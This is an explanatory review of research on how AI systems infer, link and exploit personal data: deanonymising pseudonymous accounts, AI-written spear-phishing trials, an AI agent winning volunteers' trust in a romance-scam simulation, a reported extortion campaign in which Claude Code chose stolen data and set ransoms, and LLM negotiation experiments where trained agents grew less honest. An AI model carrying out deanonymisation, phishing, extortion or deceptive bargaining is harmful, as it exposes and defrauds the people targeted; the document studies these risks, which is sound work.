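In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell published *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, which used personality questionnaires from 86,220 Facebook users and the pages each user had "liked". A statistical model that saw only the likes predicted users' answers with an average correlation of 0.56. Friends who filled in a short questionnaire about the same people reached 0.49. The model needed about 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, and 300 to beat a spouse.

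In this study, the computer judged people from their likes, while the friends relied on what they remembered of the person and answered only ten questions. Because the computer and the friends had different information, the study doesn't show that computers get more out of our data than people do, although it is often cited as proof of this.

Language models made it possible to do something similar with ordinary writing. In the 2023 paper *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, income and home town. Many of the clues were indirect. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions must turn right from the left-hand lane. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time.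 The researchers estimated that people would take 240 times as long and cost 100 times as much.

The study could not have shown that GPT-4 was more accurate than people, because it scored the model against human judgments. Nobody had confirmed facts about these users, so human annotators worked out their attributes with the help of web searches, and a model's guess counted as right if it agreed with theirs. GPT-4 would have lost marks for noticing something that the annotators missed.

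### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Knowing that a stranger is a middle-aged nurse in Melbourne is not enough to name them. Working out who they are is called deanonymisation. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this from ordinary posts.

The researchers needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so they chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers. A model summarised what each user had posted, and the researchers had names, links and other direct identifiers removed. An AI agent then searched the web to identify each person. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and in nearly all the other cases it declined to name anyone. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly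 $1.50 to $6.

Researchers describe such results by their precision and recall. Precision is the share of the names the attacker gives that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of the people who could be found that the attacker correctly identifies, here 226 of 338, or 67%. Raising one usually lowers the other, because an attacker who gives a name only when very confident makes fewer mistakes but misses more people.

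The agent did worse on two smaller sets of Reddit users, with recall between 25% and 52%. It also had some success with people who really were meant to be anonymous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues tried the agent on 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that it had correctly identified nine. No answer key exists, so people had to check the matches by hand. The success rate of 27% was almost the same as in an earlier attempt by another researcher, who identified six of 24 people, or 25%. Lermen and colleagues describe their result as 50% more matches, which compares nine with six without accounting for the larger number of people they tried.

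When a model can search the web, it is hard to tell how much of the work the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues therefore also tested language models on fixed collections of profiles. The models summarised each profile, found the most similar summaries, picked the most likely match and rated how sure they were. The researchers compared this with a classical method, adapted from an attack in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The classical method scores two profiles by the attributes they share and gives rare attributes more weight. The table shows recall at 99% precision, which means that only one in a hundred of the names given is wrong.

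| Task | Candidates | Classical method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match one person's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match one person's Reddit posts from before and after a year's gap | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% somewhat overstates the language models' advantage. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their attack for tables of ratings, so to use it here the researchers had to reduce each career to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. The attack therefore had to match people without most of the details that make them recognisable.

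In the same test, when the attack simply returned the account with the most similar summary, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%. When a reasoning model compared the 100 closest candidates and checked the best one, recall rose to 45.1%. Both methods searched the same pool of profiles, so the tenfold increase came from better use of data that the attacker already had.

The film forum test comes closest to a fair comparison with the classical method, since both approaches started from the same films, ratings and dates. Language models still did better, but they identified very few people. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places, which gave the models little information. At the looser standard of 90% precision, the models identified 3.1% of the people with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

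### How often the name would be wrong

People who link to their CV on their profile aren't trying hard to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues say such users are much easier to identify than most, even after editing, and that recall would probably be lower in practice. The models may also have seen some of the original accounts in training. More reasoning effort improved the results, which suggests that the models didn't rely only on memory, though memory may still have helped.

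The researchers are more confident about precision. They argue that an attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts than about these ones, so any name the attack produces is likely to be right. This doesn't follow, because precision also depends on the number of right answers. Suppose the agent faced 338 users who were more careful, and still named 25 people wrongly but found only 23 correctly instead of 226. Its precision would fall from 90% to 48%.

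Precision also falls when many of the people sought aren't there to be found. In most of the tests, every person had a matching account somewhere among the candidates. Let π be the share of people for whom this is true. The attacker matches a share T of them correctly and a share M to the wrong account. For a share F of the people who have no matching account, the attacker names one anyway. Then, as Lermen and colleagues show:

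precision = πT / [πT + πM + (1 − π)F]

Suppose T is 45%, M is zero and F is 1%. If half the people have an account to find, 98% of the matches are right, but if only one in a hundred does, 31% are right. In the second case, the many people without an account produce more false matches than the few with one produce correct matches.

Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that one version of their attack would keep 90% precision, and still find about 9% of the people with a matching account, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. That would require false matches for no more than about one in a million of the people without a matching account. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, so their sample can support the claim only if the attack made no false matches at the chosen level of confidence. But seeing none in 5,000 is also compatible with a true rate of 3 in 5,000, at which about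 1.5% of the matches would be right. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are unstable when matches are this rare, but the claim needs a far larger test.

These errors matter most to someone who wants to search everybody. They offer little protection from a stalker who already suspects three colleagues, because the stalker doesn't need to search 89,000 accounts and can check a name before acting on it.

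### Would a skilled investigator do as well?

Lermen and colleagues think models rely on "the same signals that a skilled investigator would recognize" and mainly reduce the effort of following them up. They say their agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, but they don't claim it has superhuman insight.

This is plausible, because any journalist would follow up clues such as an employer, a degree subject and a move from one city to another. But the main text of the paper reports no test in which investigators worked on the same profiles, so both halves of the claim are guesses. If people could have identified 90% of the 338 users, given an afternoon for each, then the agent is cheaper than they are but worse at the task. If they could have identified only 30%, the agent is finding things that people overlook.

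To run the missing experiment, researchers would only need to give experienced investigators a sample of the profiles, a web browser and a fixed amount of time, then count the right and wrong names they give. They wouldn't need comparison groups without the data, because nobody can pick a stranger out of 89,000 accounts by guessing. Varying the time limit would show whether people catch up with AI when they have longer.

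People can't search through this many profiles in the same way, because reading 89,000 of them at a minute each would take about 37 weeks of full-time work. An investigator would instead use a search engine and a few good guesses, and would miss anyone whose most revealing remark didn't contain an obvious search term. The language models' success rate falls only slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, they found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. A rough extrapolation to a million candidates gives about 45%.

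For now, AI seems to deanonymise people more cheaply rather than in a way people couldn't. The hidden-fact game is better evidence that models can extract something people don't see, since people could read the whole conversation and did little better than chance.

### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity protects people less when it costs less to learn about them. The term comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. Arrests and convictions are generally public, and anyone could have looked for them in the right courthouse, so the journalists argued that Medico had no privacy left to protect.

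The Court disagreed and ruled that the FBI did not have to release the file. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerised summary in one place. It reasoned that people still have an interest in scattered facts staying hard to find, even if each fact is public.

The ruling interprets the Freedom of Information Act, so it concerns only what the government must hand over. It doesn't stop a company, a stalker or the government itself from collecting scattered facts and putting them together. It was mostly the effort that stopped them. In a 2012 case about police who had attached a GPS tracker to a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

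Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. This is about right for someone who has spent ten years discussing their job, city and children under one username. A search that costs a few dollars can now expose them to an employer, a government or a scammer who needs a convincing story. The conclusion is too strong for someone who posts rarely and gives little away, as the film forums show.

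### Anthropic, the Pentagon and mass surveillance

In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought publicly over this. The Pentagon was using Claude and wanted Anthropic to accept any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the surveillance exception in a statement on February 26. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but objected that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that if such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

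The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal. He said it was asking only to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

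The law could forbid mass surveillance, as Parnell says, and still permit something that amounts to it, as Amodei says. The Supreme Court decided in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Government agencies have interpreted this as not applying to data they buy on the open market. A promise to stay within the law therefore does little to resolve the disagreement, which is about what the law allows.

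The Pentagon has a respectable argument that elected governments and courts are supposed to decide what surveillance is acceptable, and that a private company that writes its own limits into a contract answers to neither. But the law in question developed on the assumption that combining information about a person was slow. Congress had little reason to forbid an analyst from combining a purchased location record with a forum post when doing so took a day per person.

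The research supports Amodei's factual claim better for some kinds of data than for others. Lermen and colleagues worked with public posts and web pages, not purchased location records. Location records may well be easier to link to a name, since the address where a phone spends every night is probably its owner's home. The claim looks sound on cost. At $1 to $4 per person, a search on each of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would cost between $260 million and about $1 billion, which is small next to a defence budget of more than $800 billion.

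Accuracy is a more serious obstacle, and neither statement dwelt on it. If an agency put names to a million anonymous accounts at 90% precision, it would link 100,000 of them to the wrong person.

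## Does better use of personal data explain AI's success in fraud?

A fraudster can tolerate far more mistakes than a government agency can. An email built on the wrong person's details wastes only a few cents, so even unreliable AI-written profiles can be useful to a fraudster. AI systems do well in many tests of fraud, but most of these tests can't show whether personal data explains their success.

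In a targeted scam, criminals choose targets, learn about them, write a first message, hold a conversation and decide how much to demand. Personal data could help at every step. It can show who has money and who is lonely, and supply details for the first message. During the conversation, a scammer who remembers that the victim's mother is sick seems to care. Knowing what the victim can afford helps the scammer avoid asking for too little, or for so much that the victim gives up.

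Criminals already collect data for these purposes. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims. The gangs befriend or court strangers online, then steer them into fake investments. One survivor said workers had to learn a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations so the team could decide whether to continue.

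Fraud gangs choose their victims carefully because winning someone's trust takes weeks of work. If AI did that work cheaply, the gangs would need less information about whom to target.

### Phishing emails by AI and by experts

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away passwords. Spear phishing means tailoring the message to a particular person.

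*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities. Participants expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and recorded who clicked the link in the email.

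| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI system searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and then wrote an email based on it. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. These figures may overstate the system's ability, because participants had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find.

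The AI's emails used individual profiles, but the human experts wrote a single email for their whole group, offering places on research projects to students from any field. The experiment therefore compared AI that had personal data with humans who knew only what kind of people they were writing to. No group received AI emails written without the profiles or expert emails written with them.

Without those groups, we can't tell whether the profiles helped the AI, or whether the experts would have gained as much from them. In a survey afterwards, about 40% of the responses from people who got AI emails mentioned personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% for the experts' email. This suggests the profiles had some effect, but the experts' email attracted just as many clicks without them.

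Even the tie between AI and the experts is uncertain, because with about 25 people per group, the true difference could be nearly 30 points in either direction.

The evidence on time and cost is much clearer. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per person when they did the same work by hand for four people, while the AI did it for about four cents.

AI had also improved quickly. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reported an earlier trial with 112 people. Emails that humans designed using a set of persuasion rules got clicks from 69–79% of recipients, compared with 30–44% for GPT-4's emails.

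A follow-up with older people removed personal data almost entirely. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. The emails were templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email. This shows that AI can deceive some people without knowing anything about them individually. It doesn't show that AI does this better than people, because the study included no human-written emails. Nobody got a personalised version either, so the study can't measure any gain from using personal data.

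### A trial with all four groups

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, came much closer to the full two-by-two design. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. There was information online about roughly half of them. AI wrote personalised emails to 3,310 of these people, and a senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote to another 100. The researcher used the same kind of public web pages as the AI, and had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

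The paper reports that personalisation by AI "almost triples the click rate", from 3.7% for a generic AI email to 10.0%. This comparison overstates the effect of using personal data, because most people who got the generic email had no information online, and such people clicked less often than those who did. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have information online. The table compares only people with online information and counts only the emails that arrived.

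| Author | Without personal data | With personal data | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9% | 24.2% | 19.3 points |
| AI | 6.8% | 10.4% | 3.6 points |

The human gained about five times as much as the AI from personal data. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the two gains runs from 6 to 25 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The human also gained more on an odds scale, where personal data multiplied the human's odds of getting a click by about 6 and the AI's by about 1.6. The AI's gain is barely distinguishable from zero.

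We would expect the opposite if AI succeeded at fraud by using data better than people do. The result also differs from the GPT-4 debates, in which human debaters gained nothing from personal details. They were untrained and had to answer an argument at the same time, whereas this researcher knew how to do this work and had seven minutes for each person.

The exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. One researcher wrote all the personalised human emails, so the result may reflect unusual talent. The generic human email was a password-reset message like those in earlier training, so some employees may have recognised it. But even if that email had matched the AI's 6.8%, the human's gain from personalisation would still have been over 17 points. The personalised emails also covered different topics, such as conferences and research projects, so part of each gain may come from a better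 topic.

A larger problem is on the AI side, where GPT-4o wrote the generic email but much smaller models did the research and wrote the personalised ones. Czybik and colleagues chose models that a criminal could run privately on a single graphics card. In a small side test, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these models did. The strongest models of 2026, which none of the trials described here tested, are far more capable and may have closed much of the gap with the human. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates as in 2024, so its later publication date doesn't mean it tested newer models.

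Like the experts in the older psychology experiments, the small models did not benefit from having more information. They got clicks from 12.7% of people with short profiles, 12.1% of those with medium ones and 6.3% of those with long ones. People with long profiles were only slightly less likely to click on generic emails, so greater caution probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and strayed further from their material when they had a lot of it, so the emails contained fewer recognisable details.

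Even so, a criminal might prefer the AI because it costs less. Its emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. The human needed about 29 minutes of work per click, which would cost nearly $10 at $20 an hour.

### Which details help

Other studies confirm that personal data can make phishing more effective. In *Personalized persuasion* (2023), a laboratory experiment in which people phished other people, recipients were about three times as vulnerable when more information about them was available.

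AI can gain from personal data too. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing emails written by GPT-4o. When the model knew only where a person worked, participants said they would click on 31.9% of its emails. When it also knew their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project, the figure rose 11 points to 43.0%. Heiding's trial didn't measure this kind of gain, but this study had no human-written emails for comparison. Participants also knew that the emails were fake, so their answers don't predict how they would respond to real ones.

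Personal details helped only when they were accurate. One participant distrusted an email that mentioned lesson plans, because the job didn't involve any. A wrong guess can therefore make an email less convincing than no guess would, which limits what an attacker gains from unreliable profiles.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and 99 students wrote text messages to 25 people from the same short descriptions. Recipients said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students were at a disadvantage because they had only about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, but the researchers also helped them by removing about a third of their messages as incomplete or unusable.

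This study can't show whether AI or people gained more from personal data, because it didn't include messages written without any. The kind of data did matter. Recipients said they would click on 38% of messages about their job, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media.

AI may not use much of the data it gets. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had models write emails based on people's public Instagram posts. The posts typically mentioned eight or nine things such as people, places and organisations, but only one or two personal details appeared in each email. The models made up most of the rest. Participants found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the real ones differed in both author and data, so the writing may explain the result.

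### A week with a stranger

In romance scams, criminals can learn about victims by talking to them. Gressel and colleagues tested how well AI does this. For seven days, 22 volunteers each texted two strangers they believed were human. One was an AI agent that mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a university staff member with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

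About ten volunteers (46%) installed the app their AI partner recommended, and about four (18%) installed the one their human partner recommended. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more (p = 0.007). The difference in installations is less certain. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the p-value is about 0.03, but if even one person installed only the human's, it rises to about 0.07. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the humans a puzzle game, so the volunteers may simply have wanted one app more than the other.

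Neither partner had a file on the volunteer, so the experiment didn't test the use of prior data. But the AI did gather information during the week. Volunteers sent it 70–80% of their messages, and a program gave it a summary of each previous day's conversation. One volunteer called it "a very good listener". It may have used what volunteers told it better than the humans did, or it may just have been more attentive and quicker to reply.

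To help separate these explanations, researchers could add one group of AI partners that forget everything overnight and another of human partners who get the same daily summaries as the AI. If forgetting made little difference, the AI's success would come mostly from its manner and availability. There is a hint of this in the conversations, where the AI sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and people readily accepted an apology for being forgetful.

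The human partners were also beginners who did this as part of their ordinary jobs. Real scammers may have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. The experiment therefore shows that AI can win trust better than briefly trained people, and could do so without a compound full of workers.

The gangs seem to use AI mostly to save labour and overcome language barriers. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate, improve the tone of messages and draft replies from the chat history. Only drafting replies depends on what the victim has said. Insiders also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than full automation, and that senior specialists took over when it was time to get the money.

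### Setting the ransom

In a 2025 extortion case, AI used data to decide how much money to demand. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for it. The campaign hit at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, according to The Japan Times (2025).

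Claude "analyzed the exfiltrated financial data to determine appropriate ransom amounts", according to Anthropic, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Claude also helped decide which data to steal. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and that Claude sorted through thousands of stolen personal records to find ways to make money from them.

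This is direct evidence that criminals use AI to interpret private data as well as to write. But an accountant could also read a hospital's accounts and estimate what it could pay. The published reports of the case don't compare Claude's demands with those a human would have made, or with those made without the financial records, so we don't know whether the analysis brought in more money. The clearest advantage of using AI is that one person could go through the files of 17 organisations without hiring a team.

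### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025 was the first to include AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that "contained references" to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about a million complaints of internet crime overall that year, with losses of nearly $21 billion. AI therefore featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

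The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $21,000 overall. This doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scammer can take, because investment scams, which tend to be expensive, made up a larger share of the AI-related losses. They accounted for $632 million, or 71%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Their share of losses across all internet crime was about 41%, based on the $8.6 billion that IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, lists for them.

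The FBI says the AI figures may be too low. Victims can report a cloned voice if they later find out, but they usually can't tell whether a model wrote an email or chose them as a target. The count could also include cases where the criminals didn't use AI, such as a fake investment scheme that promised profits from AI trading.

The figures are even less informative about personal data. The FBI describes scammers using AI to make fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These mainly help make a false identity convincing. Some scams do require personal information, since cloning a voice takes a recording of the right person, and a scammer who imitates a grandson has to know that he exists. But the published totals don't separate such cases from scams that need no research.

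The FBI released its 2025 figures in April 2026, so its count for 2026 will probably not appear until spring 2027. A rise in AI-related complaints could mean more AI fraud or just more victims who suspect AI was used. To learn whether personal data helped the fraud succeed, investigators would have to record what the criminals knew about each victim before making contact.

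## Does knowing the other side's position help AI negotiate?

The extortionist had Claude read stolen accounts to find out how much each victim could pay. Any negotiator would like to know this about the other side. A simple example shows how much that knowledge should be worth.

Suppose a vendor could sell a bag of rice elsewhere for $1, and a shopper could buy one elsewhere for $2. These are their reservation prices, the lowest the vendor would accept and the highest the shopper would pay. Any price in between leaves both better off than trading elsewhere, and the $1 gap is the surplus to divide. At $1.50 each gets half. Economists often use this equal split as a benchmark because it is the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximises one side's gain multiplied by the other's. At a price of *p* dollars the product is (*p* − 1)(2 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 1.50.

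A vendor who knows the shopper's limit and can make one final offer should ask for $1.99. A sensible shopper accepts, since saving a cent is better than saving nothing, and the vendor takes 99% of the surplus. If the vendor knows only that the limit is between $1.50 and $2.50, with every amount in that range equally likely, the best single offer is $1.75. Three in four shoppers accept it, for an average gain of 56 cents. A vendor who knew each shopper's limit would gain almost $1 on average, so the knowledge is worth about 44 cents a bag.

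Real haggling rarely ends with a single offer, and the theory is harder to work out when both sides can keep talking. But the standard models of one-sided information still predict that the better-informed side gets most of the surplus.

### Informed agents that got less

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether language models gain from knowing the other side's position. Two copies of the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. An uninformed agent knew its own limit but only the range in which the other side's lay.

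In the four conditions, neither side knew the other's limit, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or both did. The researchers ran 80 trials of each condition with each of five models. The table shows the average share of the surplus that sellers and buyers got against an uninformed opponent, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Seller, uninformed | Seller, informed | Buyer, uninformed | Buyer, informed |
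|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

Every model did worse when it knew the other side's limit. In the rice example, a Sonnet seller would get about $1.29 a bag if it knew the buyer's limit, compared with $1.47 if it didn't. The sellers' information gain was between −15 and −19 percentage points, and the buyers' was between −6 and −21. An informed agent could have avoided this loss by bargaining as if it didn't know the limit.

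Not knowing the other side's limit made agents open more aggressively. A seller who knew only that the buyer's limit was between $1.50 and $2.50 would typically open at about $2.30. Roughly two-thirds of uninformed agents opened with a price that the other side could not accept without losing money, compared with 5–7% of agents when both sides were informed. The uninformed agents then conceded a lot, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead.

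Informed agents gave in to these demands. A Sonnet seller that knew the buyer's limit got 48% of the surplus when the buyer was also informed, but only 29% when the buyer wasn't. The seller had the same information in both cases, and only the buyer's behaviour changed. The seller accepted a low price from a stubborn buyer despite knowing that the buyer could pay more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness is often strength in bargaining.

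The informed agents got a poor price even though they misled their opponents, so they weren't being generous on purpose. An AI judge rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), and their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

The design made bold opening offers unusually safe. The limits always left room for a deal, and at least 97.5% of negotiations with each model ended in one. In a real market, a shopper who hears an absurd price may go to the next stall, so not knowing the other side's position would probably help less.

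### Training for profit

The same researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero without a deal. The researchers trained some versions as buyers and others as sellers, each against an untrained opponent, and tried two training methods.

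Training taught the buyer to use its knowledge of the seller's limit. In completed deals, the untrained buyer took 31% of the surplus when it knew the limit and 34% when it didn't. After training with one method, it took 65% when it knew the limit and 48% when it didn't; with the other method, it took 72% and 43%. The gain from knowing the limit therefore rose from -3 percentage points to 17 with the first method and 29 with the second.

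The trained seller mostly learned to ask for more. With one method, it took about 94% of the surplus in completed deals whether or not it knew the buyer's limit. With the other, it took more than 100%, which means the average buyer paid more than the rice was worth to them. Asking for more also lost the seller some deals. When it knew the buyer's limit, its deal rate was 13 or 28 percentage points lower than the untrained seller's, depending on the method.

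The trained agent became less honest in both roles when it knew the other side's limit. Its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points as a buyer and by 0.44 or 0.72 as a seller. The researchers had rewarded it only for profit, not for deception.

These results come from one small model whose opponents sometimes accepted a loss, which few people would knowingly do. The trained buyer also had access to the seller's limit throughout its training, which may exaggerate the difference between its results with and without that information.

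Training models to get a good price without losing deals is also hard. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first had small models imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up, but the models lost some of the extra surplus.

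### Describing an opponent and exploiting one

When a negotiation covers more than price, knowing what the other side wants can help both sides. Suppose a car dealer learns that a customer badly wants quick delivery, which costs the dealer almost nothing. The dealer should offer it in exchange for a higher price. The dealer has to both know what the customer values and demand something in return.

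In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term. An informed agent also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 trials per condition and scored each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract).

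| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's rise of 0.069 is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.001). The seller's fall of 0.044 could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows for a very small gain at most. Informing only the buyer made little difference to either side.

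The researchers had another model read the agents' written reasoning to find out what they believed. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' statements about the seller's priorities were correct, and informed sellers were also right more often than uninformed ones. This was easy to get right because the answers were in the instructions, but it shows that the agents hadn't overlooked the information.

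The agents went wrong when they acted on what they knew about the other side's position. When they moved an offer towards what they thought the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. Informed agents tended to get the least in return for such concessions. Sellers who gave up the car model or interior they preferred got almost the same price as sellers who got their way. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

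Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the final contracts were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

This seems to conflict with o3's large gain in the persuasion game MindGames when it was shown the information and preferences of the computer program it had to persuade. But o3 could persuade that program just by telling it the right facts, and the program never asked for anything in return. A negotiator has to keep using an advantage while the other side pushes for its own terms, which may be what these models do poorly.

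### Newer models and final offers

If so, models should do better when one offer settles the matter. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In the shortest negotiations, one side named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When the seller named the price, all ten models earned more as sellers if the seller alone knew the buyer's limit than if both sides knew only whether a profitable deal existed.

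This comparison is slightly unfair, because the buyers also knew a little less in the first case. But the models could clearly exploit a known limit when they had the final say. When both sides knew everything, GPT-5.1 sellers who named the price took 97% of the surplus in completed deals.

When the buyer named the price, telling the seller the buyer's limit left the seller's earnings unchanged or lower in nine of the ten models. This information was no use to the seller, who could only accept or refuse and so should have taken any price above cost. Longer negotiations are a more informative test. Their results varied by model, and an informed agent that moved second could still get less than its uninformed opponent.

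The researchers also tested auctions in which each agent submitted one final price. In all four models, sellers took a larger share when only they knew everyone's exact values, and a smaller share when only buyers did. So the losses in *Used Car Salesbots?* seem to come from haggling rather than from a general inability to use a number.

An older result also suggests that models can benefit from knowing more. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra take turns making offers. When both sides knew each other's limits, the seller, who went first, had an advantage. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, that advantage shrank considerably, unless the two limits were far apart. The instructions may have mattered, since they described the agents as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". The buyers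 and sellers in *Used Car Salesbots?* had milder characters, such as a vendor hoping for a modest profit.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) suggests that models tend not to press any kind of advantage. In the paper's supply-contract negotiations, the researchers told only the buyer whether demand for the product would be high or low, but told both agents how patient each side was. Theory predicts that the more patient side gets more. Buyers got 40% of the surplus where theory predicted 13%, and 71% where it predicted 91%. All nine models agreed to splits closer to even than theory predicted.

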